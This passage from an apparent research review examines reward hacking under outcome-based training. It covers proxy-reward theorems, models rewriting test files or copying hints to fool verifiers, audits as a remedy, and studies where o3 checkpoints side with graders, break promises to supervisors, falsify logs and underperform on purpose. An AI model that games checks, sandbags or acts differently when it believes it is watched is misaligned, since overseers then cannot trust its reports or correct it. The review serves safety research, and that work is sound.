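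Wang and Huang propose a distortion index to predict where the distortion will appear. The index is a quality's effective weight divided by its true value. They use it to explain sycophancy. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designers would want, the index for user satisfaction is high, and the model puts too much effort into pleasing people. The index ranks equally valuable qualities correctly in simple cases like the one above. But they also claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, which is false. If λ is 0.5 and the reward for correct output is lowered to 0.9, correct output has an index of 0.95 but gets 78 percent of the effort, when the ideal is 50 percent. Effort depends on how the weights compare with one another, so no single value of the index separates too much effort from too little.

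Proposition 2 formalizes the paper's argument that evaluation covers a shrinking share of the dimensions as tools multiply. Proposition 1 doesn't establish the paper's further conclusion that the distortion must grow as well. With λ at 0.5 and one quality measured with a reward of 1, raising the number of equally valuable qualities from 2 to 100 cuts coverage from 50 percent to 1 percent. The loss also falls, from 5.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because the single reward then attracts only about 4 percent of the effort. If the reward instead grows in step with the number of qualities, the loss rises from 11 percent to 80 percent. So extra tools could make hacking much worse or hardly matter, depending on how strongly the reward attracts effort.

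### What the model assumes

If λ were zero, the effective weights would equal the true ones and there would be no distortion. Wang and Huang assume that λ is positive, arguing that training couldn't align a system that ignored its evaluation. But a system could learn from its evaluations what the designers want and then pursue the unmeasured parts as well. Wang and Huang themselves recommend reducing λ. Their model contains no training process, so it can't show whether more outcome-based training would raise or lower λ, which is close to what the disposition claim is about.

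The second axiom is also too weak for the proof. It requires only that the evaluation turn many qualities into fewer numbers, while the proof needs a quality that has no effect on the score. A judge that reports only the sum of correctness and readability satisfies the axiom, yet training on that sum produces exactly the ideal split. The paper objects that overall scores of this kind lose the most information, but the loss does no harm if the remaining number is the total the designers care about. Many test suites do ignore something important, and no real judge computes the total perfectly, but the size of a judge's error has to be measured.

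The model also leaves out the behavior that worries developers most, which is raising the test score without doing the task. It assumes that a system can score higher on a measured quality only by producing more of that quality. It can therefore describe a system that neglects readable code, but not one that passes the tests with a lookup table instead of a working program. Wang and Huang cover part of this gap with a conjecture, which they say they have not proved, that above some level of capability a system gains more by making its output hard to evaluate than by improving its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom had noted that a model like theirs can include manipulation of the performance measure, so a fuller version of the argument may be possible.

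Finally, neither this result nor Theorem 1 is specific to outcome rewards, so neither can show that such rewards are worse than others.

### A guarantee for imperfect proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask when a flawed reward is still safe to use. They start with a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a proxy reasonable if its correlation (r) with the true reward is positive across the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the base policy as the behavior designers may have had in mind when they wrote the reward.

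One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to keep everyone moving. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Their main theorem guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

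Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of each behavior's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. It is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did.

For example, if the base policy produces programs in the same proportions as the group of eight date-reading attempts, it writes a working program 25 percent of the time, a lookup table 12.5 percent of the time, and a failing program otherwise. The correlation between passing the tests and being correct is then about 0.75.

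| New policy | Passes the tests | χ² | Guaranteed correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the base policy | 37.5% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Always passes, with two working programs per lookup table | 100% | 1.67 | 50% | 67% |
| Always writes a working program | 100% | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| Always writes a lookup table | 100% | 7 | 0% | 0% |

The verifier gives the last three policies the same score, but the theorem gives cause for concern only about the one that always writes lookup tables. Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective: the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ². In this example, the best policy under that objective always passes and keeps the original ratio of correct programs to lookup tables. It is correct 67 percent of the time, up from 25 percent, so by their definition no reward hacking has occurred. Yet a third of its accepted programs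 are still lookup tables, the same share as before training.

The penalty discourages lookup tables here only because the base policy rarely wrote them, and it also discourages a switch to all-honest programs. If the base policy had written two lookup tables for every working program, the penalty would have discouraged working programs more than lookup tables. Developers also need to know the correlation, which they could estimate by auditing a sample of the base policy's responses before training.

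The theorem also doesn't guarantee an improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would improve both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. In such a case, a developer who follows the guarantee avoids hacking but may end up keeping the base policy.

Their experiments were more encouraging, though uneven. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy's true score was −72.6 thousand, and optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. Optimizing with the χ² penalty raised it to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and developers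 who can't observe the true reward would have trouble choosing it.

The team also tested RLHF, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The usual penalty, based on KL divergence, gave 16.81, and one based on χ² gave 16.94. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a penalty at all. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, while χ² grows with the ratio itself, so χ² penalizes extreme changes much more.

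Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's enormous errors are not too rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the base model. The reward models they examined didn't seem to have this problem. A pass-or-fail verifier can't have it, since its reward never exceeds 1, but a policy can still learn to give many wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

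Small changes to individual actions can also add up over a long task. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step can still push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on the probabilities of individual actions fail to provide a general guarantee in such settings. Their own method penalizes changes in the situations the policy reaches, which requires training a second network to estimate those changes. This difficulty matters for coding agents, which take many steps and change their surroundings as they work.

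Other methods protect against reward hacking by being more cautious. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the true one, and it beat Laidlaw's method on worst-case results across several environments. Karwowski and colleagues stop training before any true reward within a chosen angle of the proxy could fall. This prevented every decline in their experiments but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

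This is a serious problem for reasoning models, because developers use outcome-based training to make rare successes routine. If the base policy finds a particular solution once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always uses it has a χ² divergence of 999 from the base policy, whether the solution is a valid proof or a hack. The guarantee is therefore weakest on tasks that the base model almost never solves, and models also tend to hack most on hard tasks.

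## When does training on a flawed verifier turn into reward hacking?

Theorems about proxy rewards mostly compare finished policies, but Moya and colleagues studied the training itself. They held an imperfect verifier fixed and worked out when its rewards make hacks spread faster than correct answers. In the simplest case, whichever of the two the policy already produces more often spreads faster.

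### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

If a policy gives correct responses with probability pG and hacked ones with probability pH, the verifier accepts a fraction p = pG + pH of the policy's attempts. The hacked share of accepted attempts is q = pH / p, and the fraction of all attempts that are correct is p(1 − q).

Training can therefore affect correctness in two opposing ways. More acceptance raises it, while a larger hacked share lowers it. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent. If the hacked share grows from 20 to 30 percent over the same period, correctness still improves, from 40 to 42 percent. If the hacked share grows to 40 percent, correctness falls to 36 percent. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls exactly when

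p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

So a model can hack more and still be getting better at the task.

### One choice among three responses

In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct, one hacked and one rejected response. Each response has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Language models use the same formula, called a softmax, to choose each token.

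Training raises a response's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The correct response and the hack earn the same reward, so they have the same advantage, 1 − p. The response that the policy produces more often gets the bigger push. The log-odds of hacked to correct, log(pH / pG), is the difference between the two scores, so it changes at the rate

(pH − pG)(1 − pH − pG).

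The second factor is the probability of a rejected response, which is always positive. So the hack becomes more likely relative to the correct response when pH is larger than pG, and less likely when pH is smaller.

Consider two tasks on which the policy initially hacks 2 percent of the time. On the easier task it also gives a correct response 10 percent of the time, so the log-odds change at a rate of −0.08 × 0.88, or about −0.07. On the harder task it is correct only 1 percent of the time, and the rate is 0.01 × 0.97, or about +0.01. Following the equations through the rest of training gives these results:

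| Task | Accepted | Hacked share | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, at the start | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| Easier, halfway | 50% | 8% | 46% |
| Easier, near the end | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Harder, at the start | 3% | 67% | 1% |
| Harder, halfway | 50% | 86% | 7% |
| Harder, near the end | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The same verifier and the same hack lead to a nearly perfect policy on the easier task and a nearly useless one on the harder task. This may partly explain why models hack more on hard tasks. On the harder task, correctness also rises sevenfold before it falls, so the run could look healthy in an early audit.

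The example also shows why a model's behavior before reinforcement learning matters so much. If developers first raised the chance of a correct response on the harder task from 1 to 3 percent, for example by training the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning would favor the correct response over the hack. Cutting the chance of the hack to half a percent would have the same effect.

The research group Geodesic studied a similar toy model and added two complications, one of which is that real training estimates each update from a small sample of attempts. When a correct response and a hack start out equally likely, which one takes over can depend on luck in the first few steps, especially if the sample is small and the updates are large.

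A hack may also work more reliably than honest effort. Geodesic gave honest attempts an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80 percent of the tasks, and gave the hack a reward of 1. If the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned the honest solution first. But the advantage of honest attempts shrinks as they become more common. Once 97 percent of attempts are honest and 2 percent are hacks, the average reward is 0.796. An honest attempt then beats the average by only 0.004, while a hack beats it by 0.204, and the hack starts to gain. With exact updates and unlimited training, the policy in this model always ends up hacking. A good starting point only delays this, although a real training run might end before the switch.

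### Hack bias and leakage

A language model's responses share parameters, unlike the three options in the softmax example, and Moya and colleagues' general condition takes this into account. Let sG, sH and sN be the average directions in which to adjust the parameters to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. The hacked share grows if and only if

(sH − sG) · (sG − sN) + q‖sH − sG‖² > 0.

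The second term is the "hack bias", which is never negative. Hacks make up a fraction q of the responses that training reinforces, so training shifts the policy toward hacking in proportion to q.

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. Suppose reading the test file carefully helps a coding model succeed honestly, but helps it special-case the tests even more. Rewarding honest successes then reinforces careful reading of the test file, which also helps the model hack.

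In the softmax example, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hack gains once it makes up more than half of the accepted responses. In a real network the threshold could be anywhere, since even a very rare hack gains when leakage is positive and even a common one loses when leakage is strongly negative.

Moya and colleagues saw a lower threshold in one experiment with contextual bandits, which are simple one-step decision problems. The policy's responses shared parameters, and the proportion of hacked responses grew from only 30 percent. Correctness rose at first and then fell.

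The condition describes a single moment in training. The directions change as the policy changes, so a hack that is becoming more likely now may become less likely later. Developers also can't check the condition without knowing which accepted responses are hacks.

### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose two developers run the same training on the date-reading task from the first section, down to the random seed. The first developer's program will only ever see the six test dates, so a lookup table is good enough. The second developer needs a program that can read any date. Both runs produce the same attempts, rewards and updates, but only the second involves hacking.

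Moya and colleagues use this kind of comparison to prove three limits on what anyone can do with the training record alone, even a complete one:

- **Detection.** A monitor that sees only the record must raise the alarm in both runs or in neither, so it can't reliably tell whether accepted errors exist.
- **Identification.** Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted response, there is a possible set of correct labels under which the monitor mislabels it at least half the time.
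- **Control.** No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. If the labels of the two groups were swapped, the same adjustment would do the opposite.

Collecting more attempts doesn't help, because the same verifier scores them all. Penalties for moving away from the base policy can't provide the guarantee on their own either, since they use only the policy and the verifier.

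But the proofs concern guarantees that must hold for every possible labeling of the accepted responses, including absurd ones in which the lookup table is labeled correct and the working date reader incorrect. Developers usually know enough about a task to rule these out, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that using such knowledge can avoid the limits. A reviewer who reads the code with the user's request in mind, for example, uses information that the verifier lacks.

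### Audits as a second source of information

Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses and use the labels to correct the training. The correction lowers the probability of the hacks found in the audits, but first removes any part of this adjustment that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Since every accepted response is either correct or hacked, the probability taken from hacks then goes to correct responses. In the bandit experiments, a cruder correction without this step initially made both hacked and correct responses less likely.

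The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a set of examples, of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were hacked and 40 percent were rejected. They then ran 20 rounds of group relative policy optimization, with and without audits.

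| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| No audits | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| Audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the responses, so its own scores suggested near-perfect performance.

The experiment favored auditing because the audit labels were accurate and the hack was common enough from the start for random audits to find many examples. Random audits would seldom find a hack that makes up one in 10,000 accepted responses. At scale, human experts also could not audit a quarter of the accepted responses, though a larger test suite could. If half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had passed, it would have taken about 660,000 audits.

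These results support both views of reward hacking. As long as the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, nothing can guarantee that training will favor honest work, as the structural view would predict. But developers can reverse the trend by adding a second source, such as audits, which supports the engineering view. The two sides can still disagree about how good the second source will be. If the audits also have blind spots, training will treat a hack that fools both checks as a correct response.

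### Two runs that differed only in the verifier

Helff and colleagues tested the effect of a verifier's blind spot directly, using their puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains. They trained one copy of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, against the verifier that accepts a list of train names. They trained another against a stricter verifier that renamed all the trains and cars before checking, so a general rule still passed but a list of names didn't. Each copy trained for about 500 steps.

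In the first run, the scores from the two verifiers, each out of 10, rose together until about step 250. After that, the score used as the reward kept climbing while the stricter verifier's score leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the blind spot caused the hacking, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The hacking also started late enough that a short test run might not have revealed it.

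The same study's tests of released models fit the idea that hacking prevails when models rarely succeed honestly. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 tasks, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it on 368. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 found a valid rule half the time, and GPT-5 nano did 3 percent of the time.

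Longer training also made the shortcut more common. Olmo-3 32B never took it, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, took it on 13 of the 1,000 tasks. The increase is small but consistent with the scaling claim.

### A test file that the model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied starting behavior. The task was the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model received one file containing the problem and another containing the test, and could rewrite both. The reward depended on whether the test passed. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original problem, so they could measure hacking exactly.

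Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't hacked and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of these were hacks. After this step, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent. Qwen2.5-7B almost always hacked by rewriting the test file. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on the same examples, stayed near zero.

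A separate experiment varied the proportion of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Three smaller models began hacking later when 5 percent of the examples were hacks than when 10 or 20 percent were. Llama-3.2-3B still ended up hacking about 80 percent of the time at all three proportions, but the two Qwen models settled at lower hacking rates when fewer examples were hacks.

The softmax example suggests that such a rare hack should die out unless honest solutions are even rarer. It probably survived partly because the same edit to the test file works on every problem, while each honest solution works on only one. Reinforcing the edit on one problem can make it more likely on all the others. The edit also works every time, like the perfectly reliable hack in Geodesic's model.

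Khalifa and colleagues compared several fixes on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the hacked solutions before the first stage of training worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems without hacking. This fix required the true answers only once, for a fixed set of examples. Penalizing detected hacks during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20 percent, while the share of problems solved without hacking continued to rise. Telling the model not to modify the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version of the instruction reduced that share to zero.

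*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment to test another source of information, a second reward learned from demonstrations. Although a tenth of the demonstrations contained hacks, the model hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward.

### Random and systematic errors

The title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to contradict all this. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to write short Python programs and corrupted the test results at random. In their main experiment, they reversed every result in some groups of attempts at the same prompt. Reversing 20 percent of the groups lowered the final score by less than one point out of 100, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by about two. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so the true losses could be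 greater.

Reversing a group's rewards reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability e, each answer's expected advantage is 1 − 2e times its correct value. At 20 percent, the training signal still points in the right direction, with 60 percent of its original strength. The errors were redrawn each time a prompt came up, so the policy could not learn to cause them. Random errors within a group did more damage. Flipping 10 percent of individual test results lowered the best score from 90.0 to 85.4.

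Plesner and colleagues say these experiments don't model persistent blind spots. They also trained the same model with other language models as judges, one run per judge. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2 while the judge's ratings kept rising.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the prompt or response. They trained two models on decimal arithmetic and added flaws to an otherwise perfect verifier. The table shows the percentage of new problems the models answered correctly.

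| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two models scored 20.6 and 16.2. Training with the "python" flaw therefore destroyed most of the ability they already had.

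The two words had different effects because they came with different behavior. A model can open with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic properly, so models rewarded for that word still did much of the work properly. The models that learned to say "python" wrote code and then made up its output.

To test this explanation, the researchers tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse. Phrases that tended to appear in correct answers led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers did little harm, because training made them rarer still. This is similar to leakage, since a hack spreads more easily when it accompanies successful behavior.

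A verifier's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts how much damage it will do. Egashira and colleagues found that halving the range of wrong answers a verifier accepted, to only those above the true value or only those below it, led to worse results than accepting both. Conversely, the "python" flaw had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote the word during training.

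Their results also suggest that an unreliable check can still be useful. When "python" got wrong answers accepted only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and trained almost normally. Replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step overcame most plateaus, but preventing collapse required doing so on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

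These flaws were artificial, and ordinary gaps in test suites may be less dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and the data made a gap larger than 0.75 points unlikely.

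The original tests accepted the same wrong program every time, so their errors were systematic. Yet accepted errors didn't become more common over 400 training steps, or when training continued to 800. About half of the accepted errors that Zhang examined were real bugs, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The bugs differed from task to task, so the policy may have had no general trick to learn. That would explain the contrast with Countdown-Code, where one edit passed every test. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find tricks that these missed.

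*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that most apparent contradictions between their results come from comparing different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can find and reproduce can cause plateaus or collapse. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The survey found no training studies of verifiers for agents, which work through many steps and often have more ways to interfere with their own tests.

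## Would a flawless verifier be enough, or does outcome training teach models to pursue the grader?

Even if a verifier never accepted a wrong answer, developers wouldn't know why a model gives right ones. Suppose two models each write a working program that reads dates. One writes it because the programmer asked for it, while the other has learned to work out what the tests check and deliver that. Both programs pass, so both models get the same reward, and training doesn't favor either one.

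The two models behave differently only when what satisfies the grader differs from what the programmer wants. If a customer's test file contains a mistake, the first model might report it, while the second would write code to match it. According to the disposition claim, outcome-based training favors the second kind of model even if the verifier was right throughout training. The "grader" can be any process that scores or checks the model, including a verifier in training or a monitor after release.

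### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Sometimes a simple prompt exposes reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But prompts like this are unreliable, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

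In their main paper, Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed through further training. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as an established fact. The measurement works like this:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. These are two ways of building a list in the programming language Python.
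2. Train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning these preferences.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate of list comprehensions from the first copy's.

The result is the grader gap. It would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed users, and zero for one that ignored both.

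The documents must give the two authorities conflicting preferences. In early trials they gave only one authority's preference, and the models assumed that the others agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored list comprehensions, and began using them because it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents. The documents described only what the authorities wanted, not how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't just imitate what it had read. The team repeated the test with quotation marks and error handling, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of users.

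To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. Even so, the failure makes a small gap hard to interpret.

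### Four checkpoints from one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of the reinforcement learning that produced o3. OpenAI had not yet safety-trained them. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 models, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. It then averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations.

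The later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, because better absorption should have widened those gaps too.

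The trend was clear on the short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises. The increase was smaller on a set of ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks mixed with ethical dilemmas, and for some pairings it was uncertain or slightly negative. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that these tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or that models may recall the documents less often while working on them. The first explanation would limit the finding to certain kinds of task, while the second would make the weak results a failure of measurement.

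A preference about quotation marks does little harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

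| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and used the tool anyway. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

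Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks didn't make the late checkpoint less honest, since it already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The model then kept its promise 91 percent of the time, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A grader that rewards honesty seems to produce honest behavior, but that behavior may last only as long as the model thinks a grader is checking for it.

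The beliefs are artificial, and some are absurd, such as a policy from OpenAI's leadership on quotation marks. The documents for one authority may also be more convincing than those for another. Højmark and colleagues reply that such a bias can't explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint read the same documents. They also retrained a smaller model five times on partly different samples of documents, and the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other. This is good evidence that the trend in this run is real, but much weaker evidence about other runs, or about long projects, since most of the tasks were short and simple.

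In December 2026, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such increase in reward-seeking. This could mean that reward-seeking depends on the model or the training recipe, as the engineering view would suggest. The method could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that this makes a null result on a new model hard to interpret.

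### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI found related changes in the same training run without planting any beliefs. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of a task. A model metagames when it reasons about which hidden tests will run after it submits its code, much as a player in a tabletop game might use knowledge that their character doesn't have.

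During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model never said this in tests of engineering ability, but metagaming more broadly increased in both kinds of test. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

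Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Metagaming does make reward-seeking easier, since a model that never thinks about graders can't act on beliefs about them.

Anthropic has found signs that models can be aware of a grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal patterns for environments that were easier and harder to hack, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation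 of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that thinking about the grader was helping the model score well. None of these tests measured whether the model would side with its grader against its users.

All the o3 checkpoints predate safety training, so they may be poor evidence about the models people use. OpenAI compared the last of these checkpoints with the released o3, and the results were mixed.

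| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether safety training's apparent success on the log test means the model now behaves well for better reasons or has only stopped writing its metagaming down. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 percent of the model's turns.

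Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeking model could treat safety training as another grader to please. It could learn that graders reward honesty in certain settings without coming to value honesty. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

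### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner objected in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a model can earn high rewards without caring about reward. Reward determines which behaviors become more common by changing the model's parameters, and this doesn't require the model to have any concept of reward. The CoastRunners boat, for example, circled its lagoon without any concept of a score. Højmark and colleagues accept the point, and their definition excludes the boat. A comment on *Models don't get reward* adds that a trained agent may not be trying to maximize anything.

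Reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but training may select for it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behavior that training reinforces. Any habit that accompanies success can spread this way, even if the verifier doesn't check for it.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, a trait changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with success. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and a flawless verifier correctly passes four. The model thinks about the grader in three of the successful attempts and one of the failures. The covariance is 3/8 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.125, so training makes the habit more common. If the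 habit appeared in two successes and two failures, the covariance would be zero. In experiments with group relative policy optimization, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes measured in language models.

Whether outcome training teaches models to pursue the grader depends largely on whether thinking about the grader improves their scores. It clearly can when the verifier has a loophole. It can also help when the verifier is right but the instructions are incomplete, as in the SWE-bench tasks whose tests covered features missing from the description. A model that considers what the tests might check will do better on such tasks. Developers who want to remove this incentive would have to fix the instructions as well as the verifier.

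*Physics of RL* (2026), a post about a mathematical toy model, asks when such a habit would take over. The average reward in an environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward when it does, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. The post calls l the "local skill", because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others.

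If training follows the gradient of this reward, the log-odds of reward-seeking change at the rate p(1 − p)(s − l), so reward-seeking grows as long as it earns more than the local skill. But if reward-seeking starts out rare, nearly every attempt trains the local skill, which may come to earn just as much before reward-seeking becomes common. On a single task, initially rare reward-seeking becomes common only if its initial advantage is large enough or it improves fast enough.

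Adding environments can change the result. Suppose that thinking about the grader in one environment makes it more likely by the same amount in all the others, while local skills don't transfer. With n environments, training then pushes reward-seeking n times as hard, but each local skill improves at the same speed as before. While p is small, 1/p falls by about n × G, where G is reward-seeking's lead (s − l) summed over time until the local skill catches up.

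For example, let G be 5 and let reward-seeking start in one attempt out of 1,000. With 100 environments, 1/p falls from 1,000 to 500, so reward-seeking only doubles, to one attempt in 500. With 190 environments it reaches one in 50, and at around 200 it rises sharply. If it started ten times rarer, it would need about ten times as many environments. The post's simulations show a similar relationship when the environments differ from one another, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do.

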